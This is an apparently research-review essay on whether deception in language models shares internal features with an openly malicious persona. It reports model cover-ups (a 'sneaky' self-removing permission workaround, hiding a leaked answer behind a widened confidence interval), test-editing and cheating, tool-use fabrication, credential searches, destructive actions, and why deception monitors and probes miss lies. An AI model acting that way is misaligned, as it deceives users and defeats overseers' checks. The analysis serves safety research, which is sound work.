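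But the researchers measured the latent on the 44 prompts of the main test. They did not report its activity while the model was removing a safety check or claiming to have used a missing tool. The result therefore shows that training on cheating shifted the model towards the toxic persona in general, but not that the persona is active when the model deceives, which the activation test requires.

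The shift may have a fairly mundane explanation. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona. This made it better at predicting the answers in every training set of incorrect advice and worse in almost every set of correct advice, which fits their explanation of emergent misalignment. If a disreputable character is also more likely to write code that cheats, fine-tuning on cheating would raise the latent in the same way. The training could then have raised the latent and increased deception separately, without either causing the other.

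The appendix also reports the latent for only one of the two cheating models, GPT-4o, which copied cheating from examples. It omits o3-mini, which discovered cheating under pressure to score well. Measuring the latent in o3-mini would be more valuable because its case looks more like what could happen by accident in real training.

Training on reward hacking also changes the internal features of smaller models. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking. They trained classifiers on autoencoder features to tell the hacking version of each model from an ordinary one. The classifiers' scores on new versions, trained on mixtures of hacking and ordinary data, rose with the share of hacking data.

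These classifiers learned from the hacking models themselves, so they could have picked up any consistent difference, including one of style, and we can't tell from them whether that difference resembles a toxic persona. When the models reasoned step by step, the hacking score in Llama was highest early on and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Model diffing would hide this kind of pattern because it averages over a whole answer.

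### A separate feature for deception

In a second search, described in the appendix, Wang and colleagues again compared the cheating GPT-4o with the original model, this time on the prompts from the three deception tests. They then steered the original model with the 100 features that stood out most after fine-tuning.

The researchers compared two features with the toxic persona latent. One, which they call the "deception" latent, is highly active on conversations in which one character lies to or deceives another. It was the second most effective feature at increasing tool deception. The other is active on descriptions of crimes and was the most effective at increasing oversight sabotage.

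| Feature added to the original GPT-4o | Tool deception | Oversight sabotage | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Description of crimes | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Toxic persona | No increase | Increase | Increase |

In the steering test, adding the toxic persona latent to the original model did not make it bluff more about tools, so the latent's rise is not enough to explain the cheating model's bluffing. The latent might still contribute in combination with other changes from fine-tuning. The deception latent is a plausible candidate for at least part of the cause.

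The deception latent is not one of the ten features that most strongly control emergent misalignment. This suggests that GPT-4o has a feature that contributes to misleading answers but is not a main cause of openly malicious ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the toxic persona latent. The researchers picked the deception latent from 100 candidates because it raised these tool deception scores, whereas they picked the toxic persona latent for its effect on a different test. Because of this selection, the deception latent's effect could be smaller on new questions, but the selection can't explain why the toxic persona latent had no positive effect at all.

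Oversight sabotage looks more closely related to open malice. Adding the toxic persona latent increased it, and the feature that produced it most effectively is active on descriptions of crimes. This may be because removing a safety check is something a villain would do. But the appendix reports only the effects of adding features, so it doesn't show whether the cheating model's sabotage depends on the toxic persona latent.

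The result for invented facts is harder to interpret. Inventing the outcome of an event after the training data ends seems very similar to inventing the output of a missing tool, since the model can't know the answer in either case, but the toxic persona latent increased only one of them. Perhaps the persona involves bluffing about some things and not others, or perhaps the difference reflects the particular questions. Wang and colleagues call this work preliminary, and a contrast between two such similar tests is too little to support a strong conclusion.

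### Is tool deception deliberate?

How much this dissociation matters depends on whether tool deception is strategic. Suppose a user asks how many seconds a program takes to run, and the model can't run it. A confident answer of "3.2 seconds" would mislead the user about the program, and probably also about what the model had done.

The test gives the same score whether the model represents that it never ran the program and gives a figure anyway to satisfy the user, or is confabulating.

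The history of tool deception offers a little support for the strategic reading. According to Wang and colleagues, Chowdhury and others discovered the behaviour in a pre-release version of o3, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, and suspected that reward hacking and training on outcomes were partly responsible. A model rewarded whenever its work appears successful may learn to make its work appear successful. Tool deception would then have served a purpose during training, but the model could have kept the habit without representing that purpose.

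Training o3-mini on cheating increased its tool deception but didn't substantially increase how often it invented facts, which is also evidence that it hadn't just become more prone to making things up. In GPT-4o both increased, so confabulation is a more natural explanation there. Finding a deception latent doesn't settle whether the deception is strategic, because the latent's label comes from conversations about lying. A feature for fictional liars could make a model bluff even when the bluff serves no goal of the model's.

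In oversight sabotage, the model has a goal that removing the safety check helps to achieve, but it may remove the check openly and say that it has done so. Tool deception does involve a misleading answer, but without a clear goal. Neither test by itself establishes strategic deception, which requires misleading someone in order to achieve a goal.

### Dishonesty after training on bad advice

A better way to separate lies from errors is to first find out what the model believes. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models fine-tuned on insecure code, wrong maths and wrong medical advice, using two existing benchmarks. In MASK, a model answers a factual question in a neutral setting, then again under pressure to say something else. It is dishonest if the two answers differ. DeceptionBench also uses the model's written reasoning, and a case counts as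 deceptive when the reasoning agrees with the neutral answer but the final answer under pressure does not.

In one example, a fine-tuned model told a customer that a product was healthy, although in a neutral setting it acknowledged that the product was under investigation for harmful substances. This is much closer to a deliberate lie than making up a running time, because the model had the relevant fact and there was an obvious reason to hide it.

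Llama 3.1-8B generally became less honest after training on bad examples. On the MASK questions about providing facts, its honesty score was 55.1 after training on correct medical advice and 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice. On the disinformation questions, it was 71.2 after training on secure code and 36.8 after training on insecure code. Training on wrong maths did not lower its honesty on the disinformation questions.

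DeceptionBench has a category specifically for strategic deception. The original model's rate was 23.25%, and the fine-tuned versions had the following rates:

| Training subject | Correct examples | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 23.68% | 43.18% | 34.88% |
| Maths | 26.67% | 31.11% | 36.36% |
| Medicine | 26.67% | 40.00% | 35.56% |

Every kind of bad training raised the rate. In code and medicine, subtly wrong examples raised it more than severely wrong ones. This would be interesting if it held up, because subtle errors are less like the work of an openly malicious character. But judging from the percentages, the category has only about 45 questions, so the difference in medicine is about two answers.

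Some of the benchmark's cases are also questionable examples of deception. In one, the model classified an advertising plan as unethical in its reasoning but recommended it anyway. The person who asked for the advice may not have been misled about anything, so this case seems closer to overt misalignment.

Hu and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, so their results can't show which features rose. Many of their models may also have become openly malicious, because the training sets resemble those that cause emergent misalignment. The results show that this kind of training can produce lies under pressure, but they don't show whether lying and malice share a cause inside the model.

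Experiments with small doses of bad data come closer to separating deception from open malice. Mixing just 1% of wrong medical advice into an ordinary training set lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's honesty on the MASK facts questions by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's by 8%. Small doses also raised the activation of the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o before any open misalignment appeared. Because these results come from different models, they don't establish that a small dose activates the toxic persona slightly and that this causes dishonesty before malice.

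That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it combines results from different models and data. The share of bad data doesn't have a consistent effect on deception either. On DeceptionBench, Llama's overall deception rate was 25.70% with no bad data and 21.11% with 5%. Qwen's strategic deception rate was 44.44% with 2% bad data and 31.11% with 20%.

Hu and colleagues also made a model less honest without training it on deliberately wrong answers. Llama acted as a therapist for simulated users, some of whom wanted support for unhealthy ideas, such as a person with a history of alcoholism who felt an urge to binge. The users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the highest-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.93% when none of the users wanted such support and 36.52% when all of them did. A model trained this way learns to please people rather than to act like a villain, so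 it would be a good place to check whether the toxic persona latent is specific to malicious characters or rises with dishonesty whatever its cause.

### Cheating under pressure

Training had altered all the models discussed so far. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what happens inside unmodified models as they move from honest attempts at a task to cheating. They hypothesized that models cheat when a task is going badly, as people sometimes do.

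They had each model write stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but the model could not say so outright or use emotional words. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference in mean activations between the two groups gave a direction that they call task badness. When the researchers told a model that its code had failed the tests for the Nth time, activation along this direction rose with N until about the tenth failure.

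They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with tests that contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass, and told it not to change the tests. In the ten turns before a run's first cheat, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching period. The size of the rise distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.77. The absolute level was much less useful, since 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which other runs cheated.

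Steering suggests that the task badness direction helps cause the cheating. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction at 0.25 times the activation's length reduced cheating to 39%. On another task, adding it at the same strength raised cheating from 41% to 87%. This strength is about ten times the natural rise, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

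The direction is quite unlike a toxic persona. About 34% of its squared length lies in the space of emotion directions, and it is closest to those for desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. Activation along the directions for guilt and remorse also rose before Qwen cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues didn't measure the toxic persona latent or an evil persona vector, though, so those could have risen at the same time. The experiment does show that a model can be pushed towards misconduct by a direction that researchers found without using any examples of malice.

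The pattern was weaker in the other two models. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise before cheating on the impossible tasks, and steering could both increase and decrease its cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Subtracting it still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not produce a corresponding increase.

Some of this cheating was clearly deliberate. After 23 failures on a programming problem, GPT-OSS wrote in its reasoning, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat". But deliberate rule-breaking doesn't always involve deceiving anyone. When Qwen edited a test, it typically gave a reason, such as that the test contained a typo. The excuse was partly true, since the tests were contradictory, and anyone could see the edit.

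When the researchers subtracted task badness at twice the earlier strength, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a failure message. The steering more likely impaired Qwen's ability to recognize failure than made it lie. False claims of success are therefore poor evidence of deceptive intent, and the same caution applies to the tool deception scores.

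After Qwen cheated, task badness also fell from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8% by the last three turns, close to its level on a solvable task. In honest runs that kept failing, it stayed at 5.6%. A model would have to hide its cheating afterward, when it reports on its work. If the same pattern holds there, the state that led the model to cheat would have mostly faded by then.

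## Which features are active while a model conceals something to reach a goal?

A model that cheats may say so openly, so hiding the cheating is a separate step. The most detailed published account of that step is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took unauthorised actions, usually without much apparent reflection, and in rare cases then hid what they had done. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in two of these cases of hiding, both from its own staff's programming sessions. Anthropic says it has not seen the same behaviour in the final version.

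### Two cover-ups

In the first case, the model needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. After a long search it found a workaround, which it called "sneaky", and designed it to disable itself after running. In a code comment, the model gave the innocent reason that this would keep later comparisons between files clean.

The second case is closer to an ordinary lie. The model's instructions prohibited it from reading certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it accidentally ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without mentioning the leak and widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

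| Case | What the model was doing | Features that were active |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Planning the workaround | Backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware |
| Permissions | Writing the line that activated it | Concealed or deceptive actions |
| Permissions | Running the clean-up | Strategic manipulation |
| Leaked answer | Running the search that was too broad | None of concern |
| Leaked answer | Seeing the answer | Cheating, privileged information, "point of no return" |
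| Leaked answer | Reasoning that the leak was unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Leaked answer | Widening the interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

The leaked-answer case meets Shi and colleagues' conditions for strategic deception fairly well. The model had an objective, considered what a reader would think, and chose the misleading interval for that reason. All of this is clear from its written reasoning, so calling the case strategic doesn't depend on the features. Shi and colleagues also predicted that a strategic deceiver would represent the recipient's beliefs, and a feature for avoiding suspicion roughly fits that prediction.

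The timing is the most persuasive part of the evidence. None of the worrying features were active when the model ran the search, so they weren't simply a response to a task involving forbidden records. But after the leak, the model also began to write about what would look implausible, and a feature that tracks talk of suspicion would become active whether or not it contributed to the deception. Anthropic doesn't report steering these features in either case, so it isn't clear whether removing any of them would have stopped the cover-up.

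The labels mostly concern hiding things and breaking rules. The malware features are the closest to overt misalignment, which training on insecure code can produce. But they may have been active simply because the model was writing code to get around a permission check, as malware often does.

Anthropic doesn't mention whether an evil persona vector or anything resembling the toxic persona latent was active during the cover-ups. It listed only notable active features, so the omission doesn't show that these were inactive. Researchers also couldn't look up the toxic persona latent directly in Claude, because it belongs to an autoencoder for GPT-4o. They would first have to find its counterpart.

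### Putting activations into words

Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model it had trained to describe the content of a single token's activation in ordinary language. Anthropic had experimented with the tool under the earlier name "activation oracle" when assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

In the permissions case, the verbalizer's descriptions conveyed mounting excitement while the model was planning the workaround, with phrases such as "OH WAIT - even better!". The verbalizer described the self-removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In the leaked-answer case, one description was "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

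These sentences are easier to understand than a feature label, but also easier to overinterpret. A verbalizer is a language model, and Anthropic warns that it may confabulate, for instance by inventing details of the context. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported only if it appears consistently in the verbalizer's output, especially across several tokens.

The warning matters most for claims about motives. In the leaked-answer case, the model had already written that it wanted to avoid an implausible interval, so the verbalizer may have been paraphrasing that thought. In the permissions case, the model gave an innocent reason, but the verbalizer's output described a motive that wasn't innocent. The output could reveal a hidden motive, or it could be a plausible story about code that looks like malware. The strategic manipulation feature supports the first reading, but the two tools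 aren't fully independent because both work from the same model's activations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes similar work with a natural language autoencoder. This tool also turns an activation into a verbal explanation. A Claude-based investigator with access to the tool reviewed transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written.

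In one example directly relevant to tool deception, the model was rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game. It reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running code. At those tokens, the explanations included "never actually ran it in the session" and described the passage as a fabricated summary of an experiment.

Unlike the tool deception scores for GPT-4o and o3-mini, this case is some evidence that the model represented its claim as false and wasn't confabulating. It isn't clear what goal the made-up claim served, beyond making the work look complete.

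The investigator also found other kinds of concealment, including cases where the model represented a caveat as important but left it out of the answer, or represented an action as against the rules but described it as routine. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic didn't consider the patterns signs of significant misalignment. Because the investigator looked for these patterns in transcripts that were already suspicious, the results don't measure how often they occur.

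In a separate behavioural test, Anthropic gave Claude models coding tasks with files that contained the solution. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time, which suggests that some kinds of non-disclosure are common. Many of these omissions may not have been attempts to mislead anyone, and Anthropic doesn't report which features were active.

### Secrecy features without a lie

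Features with sinister labels can also be active when it is doubtful that the model is deceiving anyone. In another session with Mythos Preview, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave the setting out but add a comment telling the user to supply it when starting the program.

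Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active as the model wrote this comment, though the text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model viewed the workaround as legitimate because the task required the setting and the user would decide. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that it was wrong. The classifier also blocked the workaround, and the model then wrote a clean script.

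The verbalizer could be wrong about the model's view. But the comment described the workaround openly, so a reader of the script could have seen what the model was proposing. An alarm based on the secrecy features would probably have gone off anyway. Such an alarm might be useful to a developer who wants to know about every attempt to avoid a safety check, but it wouldn't measure deception.

The strategic manipulation feature is similarly broad. During training, it was active while Mythos Preview searched for files showing how its work would be scored. The model may have been preparing to exploit the scoring, but it wasn't misleading anyone by searching. In another training episode, a software bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active, even though emptying the files was a valid solution.

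In one case of deception by omission, an automated auditor was testing a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, from partway through training. When the model searched the web for research into the internals of AI systems, the auditor supplied fake news reports that Anthropic had closed its own research team amid a scandal. The model knew that the user couldn't see the search results. It left out the reports and wrote a cheerful summary of the field from its existing knowledge.

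Anthropic examined this transcript with an autoencoder of about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injections (instructions planted in material a model reads) was active on the fake reports. Before the answer began, features for ignoring prompt injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" became active. A "fake explanations" feature became active as the answer continued.

Anthropic thinks the omission probably came from training that taught the model to ignore suspicious tool outputs. The same sequence appeared in several ordinary training transcripts. In one, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. Developers often want a model to say nothing about such an instruction, but this model still represented its silence as holding something back.

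Anthropic checked this interpretation by asking the model to continue the transcript as a document analysing the conversation, so that it wasn't speaking as the assistant. Of 30 analyses of the search case, 12 raised the possibility that the answer was uncooperative or deceptive, although the model mostly approved of resisting what looked like an attack. This supports the view that it could recognise the omission as a kind of deception. It doesn't show that the wish to deceive caused the omission, and a trained habit of ignoring injections explains the behaviour more simply. (A fraud feature in the same model was also active during harmless role-play.)

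These models seem to have features that track withholding information and getting around rules, whether or not the purpose is hostile. This makes the features quite different from a toxic persona, but also imperfect markers of strategic deception.

### What makes the model go ahead

Anthropic did test what causes destructive actions. It collected real sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model continue many times, while steering it with a large set of emotion vectors, persona vectors and autoencoder features.

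Three groups of directions had reliable effects:

- Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed, reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions.
- Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.
- Persona vectors for rigour, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", also increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.

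The same pattern appeared without steering. Before a destructive action, activity was higher along the positive emotion vectors and lower along the negative emotion and rigour vectors than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion leads the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it pause and consider the risks.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in *Breaking Bad*, where a direction close to desperation and frustration made Qwen cheat more. But the two kinds of misconduct may differ in how much thought they need. A model can issue a destructive command without thinking, but when it is stuck on an impossible test, it has to think of a way to cheat. If so, we can't assume that the directions behind destructive actions also control concealment, because choosing an interval that would avoid suspicion took deliberation,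 and a more careful model might do it better.

Anthropic doesn't mention an evil vector in its discussion of the panel, so we can't tell from these results whether one would have mattered. The rigour vectors may still be related to emergent misalignment. Nadaf found that directions separating reckless speakers from cautious ones were needed for broad misalignment in a Qwen model, and caution protected Mythos Preview against destructive actions. It would be reasonable to look for an overlap between the rigour vectors and Nadaf's directions, but it would reflect shared carelessness rather than deceit.

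A model's awareness of being tested may also affect how often it deceives. Anthropic subtracted directions for test awareness from Opus 4.5 and found that misaligned behaviour increased only slightly, in a few settings. According to natural20's newsletter article *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, a similar intervention increased deception slightly more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. These small effects suggest that a direction with no obvious connection to malice can influence how often a model deceives.

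Anthropic also tested whether training had created the misconduct in Mythos Preview. It cut flagged transcripts off before the misaligned action and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness were more common in the final model, while deception and concealment were modestly less common. So the pretrained model would already continue such a transcript deceptively, although it may simply have been continuing subtle misbehaviour in the opening.

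Anthropic couldn't trace these changes to particular features. It found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and how its activity changed over training, and the same feature could have different effects at different stages. The lack of correlation matches Vetter and colleagues' result for emergently misaligned models.

### When more of a bad feature means less bad behaviour

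In one session, Mythos Preview searched aggressively for login credentials that it hadn't been given, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. In steering experiments, amplifying this feature strongly suppressed the search, often because the model stopped, said the task was unsafe and refused to continue. This suggests that the feature didn't simply drive the behaviour, since amplifying it should then have made the search more persistent.

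Subtracting the feature also reduced the search for credentials, but in a different way. The model never considered looking for them and carried on with the task by ordinary means, rather than refusing.

Anthropic saw the same pattern with other features linked to overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions. Strongly amplifying these features often suppressed the action, even at strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. In some settings, moderate amplification increased the misaligned action, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths.

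Anthropic explains this by saying the features have two effects. They represent the forbidden action, which makes the model more likely to consider it, but they also carry a negative connotation that can trigger refusal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model without steering considers an action 40% of the time and always takes it. With moderate steering, it considers the action 80% of the time but refuses in a quarter of those cases, so it takes the action 60% of the time. With stronger steering, it considers the action 90% of the time but refuses in 95% of those cases, so it takes the action only 4.5% of the time.

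A feature that is active during a cover-up could be helping to cause it, or could be part of a warning signal that was too weak to stop it. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o behaved differently from Claude's transgression features, since adding it produced villainous answers. This suggests that Claude's features have a different function, but the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic steered a different model partway through a session, and a small amount of steering with a transgression feature could also make the model's behavior worse.

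It also compared the unsafe code feature with its emotion vectors, which were made from stories about characters experiencing each emotion. The ten closest vectors all represented negative, high-arousal emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This is only weak evidence of a link to open malice, because the cosine was 0.13, which is probably above chance but still close to perpendicular.

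Someone reacting to wrongdoing could feel hatred, disgust and rage as easily as the wrongdoer could. Amplifying the feature tended to produce refusals, so disapproval seems the better interpretation.

### Lies that the "deception" features missed

By contrast, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that features labelled as deception were mostly inactive while models lied. The researchers adapted a party game in which most players belong to one team and a hidden leader belongs to the other. They told each model that it was the hidden leader and gave it an invented history of five rounds. The other players then asked it directly which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and the rules against lying were not enforced.

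All 38 models lied at least once, but some played only two games and none played more than 30, so this doesn't establish how often any of them lies. Grok 3 lied in two of ten games. Some of the lies were clearly planned, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included an assessment of whether the other players would believe it. The models were prompted to play ruthlessly to win, so their lies were less spontaneous than Claude's cover-ups.

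DeLeeuw and colleagues examined labelled features in only two of the models. For Gemma 2, they used public autoencoders whose labels a language model had written. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies and in selected examples from the insider trading experiment by Scheurer and colleagues. One feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

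So even in this study, something related to concealment was active during the lies. The appendix also describes the betrayal and political falsehood features as "consistently flagged". This may only mean that the researchers' keyword search kept finding them, but it leaves some doubt about how inactive they were.

The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 hand-picked features, many of them labeled as related to deception. In a version of the game about snails and slugs, turning these features fully down or fully up didn't reliably stop the model from lying about its team. The method could suppress other topics. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

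There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes stopped the lying but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions. One deception feature, for people falling for trickery, could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't, so a feature can be enough to cause a lie even if suppressing it doesn't prevent one.

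In a separate analysis, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading. They compared average feature activity when the model carried out the trade with average activity when it refused. Without using any labels, they found patterns that separated the two groups.

They interpret this as evidence that unlabelled features can identify deceptive behaviour. The result is reasonable evidence that the activations distinguish trading from refusing, but fairly weak evidence about concealment, because carrying out a trade isn't the same as lying about it afterwards. The most discriminating features in the smaller autoencoder also seem to represent the subject and format of the text: they were for quantity fields in data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades.

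### Forty-three features that mark concealment

Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, started from activations rather than labels. The model organism, a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, was Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the snails and slugs game. Researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then to hide this.

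Hoffend used 3,573 pairs of responses, in which one response concealed the objective and the other confessed it. In an earlier analysis, he had found 43 features that were more active on the concealing responses, after a strict correction for testing many features at once. In the follow-up, he selected four features and measured them at three stages of training. The table shows the average activation on concealing responses minus the average on confessing ones.

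| Feature | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, absent in the original model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634, changes direction with training | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features distinguished concealment from confession only after the final stage of training, when researchers challenged the model about its objective and trained it not to reveal that objective. Learning to exploit the biases did not make the features distinguish the two. Hoffend concludes that the internal signs of concealment can change during training, so a detector built at one stage might fail at the next.

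The two deflection features seem closer to ordinary assistant behavior than to overt malice. One is associated with praising or validating the user before changing the subject, and the other with standard phrases about being an AI assistant. If a model can conceal something through polite evasion, it could seem more like a typical assistant while doing so. That would fit the suggestion that OpenAI's assistant persona feature need not become less active when a model deceives, although Hoffend didn't measure that feature.

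But his method can't establish that the features serve a goal. He fed each response to the model without the conversation that led to it, so the model was processing finished text rather than generating an answer in which it could conceal something. The differences may reflect how concealing and confessing answers are written. The data set's name also suggests it was used to train the model to resist questioning. If so, the features may have changed partly because the model was trained on these same responses.

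Hoffend also tested whether the model reasoned strategically about its evaluators. He told it that reward models, human reviewers or general readers preferred a certain style, such as bullet points. The model adapted 80.0% of the time for both reward models and reviewers, and 78.4% for readers. These similar rates are consistent with concealment being a learned habit, but following a stated preference is very different from hiding an objective, so the test provides little evidence about strategy. He ran no steering experiments, and he acknowledges that his statistical tests treated paired responses as independent.

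### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers chose their features. An automatic label summarises the texts on which a feature is most active, and texts about deception usually mention lying or betrayal, which a good lie doesn't. A model that falsely says it is a loyal snail uses the same words as an honest player, so there is no reason to expect a feature that tracks the topic of deception to become active. Anthropic had the opposite problem in its monitoring, where some features were active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and it discarded those cases.

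The studies also searched differently. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose a few labels in advance for Gemma 2 and checked whether features with those labels were active, so they could easily have missed a relevant feature with an unexpected label. Anthropic searched very large sets of features for notable activity, which makes it easier to find something suspicious by chance.

If 3,000 features in an autoencoder had sinister labels and each were active at random on one token in 100,000, a passage of 1,000 tokens would contain about 30 activations of these features on average. Anthropic's timing evidence makes chance a less likely explanation for the leaked-answer case, but two selected transcripts don't show how often the same features are active in honest work.

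The size of the autoencoder may matter too. One of the public sets that DeLeeuw and colleagues used for Gemma 2 has about 16,000 features, whereas Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.5 has about 3 million. Because a small autoencoder has fewer features to cover the same activations, it might have a single broad feature for secrecy where a larger one has separate features for holding back one's thoughts and giving fake explanations.

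The choice of layer is another possible cause, because a model may compute a plan at one depth and turn it into words at another. Anthropic's autoencoder for Mythos Preview reads a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and the public Llama 3.3 70B autoencoder that DeLeeuw and colleagues cite was trained at a similar depth, on layer 50 of 80. Layer choice therefore seems a less likely reason for the failed steering in Llama, though it could still explain why the Gemma features were inactive.

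Researchers also combined activations across tokens in different ways. When monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that maximum was in the top 1% of a comparison set. This can catch a feature that is active only briefly. Hoffend averaged the model's activations over the whole response and then passed the average through the autoencoder.

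The order of those two steps matters. In a simple autoencoder, a feature's activation is

f = max(0, w·h − b),

where w·h measures how strongly the activation expresses the feature and b is a threshold. Take a response of 100 tokens and a threshold of 1. Suppose that w·h is 6 on the five tokens where the model avoids suspicion, and 0 elsewhere. Encoding each token separately gives a value of 5 on those five tokens and an average of 0.25. Averaging first gives a w·h of 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the feature appears to be completely inactive.

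A feature for a polite, evasive tone might have a w·h of 1.5 on every token, and both methods would give 0.5. Hoffend notes that averaging first may hide features that are rarely active. This may help explain why he found features of style while Anthropic found brief activity related to suspicion and manipulation.

His method should be better suited to finding features for a villainous character, since many of the features that control emergent misalignment in GPT-4o stay active over long stretches of text. However, the follow-up describes only four features. It interprets two of them as deflection and a third, tentatively, as a "hide this" signal. It does not establish whether any of the 43 features resembles the toxic persona latent.

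## Do detectors built from one kind of misbehaviour recognise the other?

One way to look for shared features is to build a detector from one kind of misbehaviour and run it on another. Suppose deception shifts a model's activations by 4 standard deviations along one direction, and other variation is equally large in every direction. A detector that reads a different direction would register only part of that shift, equal to 4 times the cosine between the two directions. If a detector built from openly malicious answers had a cosine of 0.3 with the deception direction, it would register a shift of 1.2 standard deviations.

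If the scores are normally distributed and deception shifts them by d standard deviations, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, the detector catches a share Φ(d − 2.33) of the deceptive ones.

| Cosine with the deception direction | Shift | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 3% |
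| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 95% |

At a cosine of 0.3, the detector misses most of the deception, even though its AUROC of 0.80 suggests successful transfer. If 10 of a model's 10,000 answers were deceptive, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 honest answers and probably catch one of the ten deceptive ones.

Real detectors can do worse than these formulas suggest. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash and ran probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the positive transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If scores were normally distributed, the same AUROC would correspond to about 71%. This comparison is rough because the benchmark counts false alarms per turn and detections per transcript.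 The probes also measure how GLM processes a record of deception, which may differ from what happened inside Gemini.

### From instructed lies to strategic ones

Most deception probes are trained on instructed lies. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes also work when a model deceives for a purpose, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, describe that study's training data as pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and role-play scenarios. The tests were more realistic and included concealing an insider trade and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation).

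*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. This is good evidence that instructed and strategic lies have something in common inside Llama 3.3 70B. But the probes were trained to distinguish honesty from dishonesty, so the result doesn't show whether either kind of lie involves a toxic persona. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cautioned that their probes weren't robust enough to serve as a defence on their own.

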